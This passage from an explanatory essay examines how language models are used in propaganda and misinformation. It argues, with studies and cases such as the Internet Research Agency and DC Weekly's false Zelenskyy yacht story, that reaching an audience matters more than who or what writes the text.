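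These figures end less than five months after ChatGPT's release, and the models have become much better since. They show that unreliable sites quickly adopted machine writing, but they are a poor guide to how much of it those sites publish in 2026.

AI companies can also detect some misuse of their own systems, but not misuse of models that people download and run on their own computers. In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that groups linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used their tools. VICE's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing* lists the uses as translation, coding, research and writing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. Phishing is deceptive writing, but the list does not include news articles. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that, by 2026, covert influence operations were using AI to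 hold text conversations with the public.

### Reaching readers

A false article has no effect if nobody reads it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. Most experiments measure only acceptance. According to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), research on AI persuasion usually measures opinions "under enforced exposure". Few people outside a paid study would spend 14 minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot run by someone they don't know.

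Small differences in persuasiveness matter less than differences in audience. In the propaganda experiment, GPT-3's unselected articles would have needed about a fifth more readers than the originals to persuade the same number of people. A single popular account could easily supply those extra readers, but doubling the number of articles would not help if the same people read the same amount.

Propagandists could reach huge audiences before language models existed. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people in its campaign around the 2016 American election, and Facebook estimated that up to 126 million of its users may have seen the agency's posts. A model could replace some of the writers, but the agency also needed accounts that people would follow and whose posts they would share.

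DC Weekly's greatest success, which followed the same pattern, was helping to spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The operation had crafted this story carefully, and the thousands of rewritten articles around it mainly made the site look like a real news outlet. Automated writing may have helped the story seem credible, but the story reached its audience through people with large followings.

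Some evidence suggests that Reddit users read machine-written misinformation. Hanley and Durumeric found that the number of such articles posted there rose by 131 per cent between January 2022 and March 2023, while comments on those posts rose by 631 per cent. A few popular threads could account for much of the increase in comments, and some commenters may have been disputing the articles. The machine-written share of articles on misinformation sites more than quadrupled over about the same period, so sharing seems to have grown more slowly than production.

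This is why CSET recommended focusing on the fake accounts and other infrastructure that spread a campaign's messages, instead of trying to determine who or what wrote them. Goldstein and colleagues make a similar suggestion and note that finding the infrastructure works equally well against human writing. This approach would not stop a false story once real people had begun to share it.
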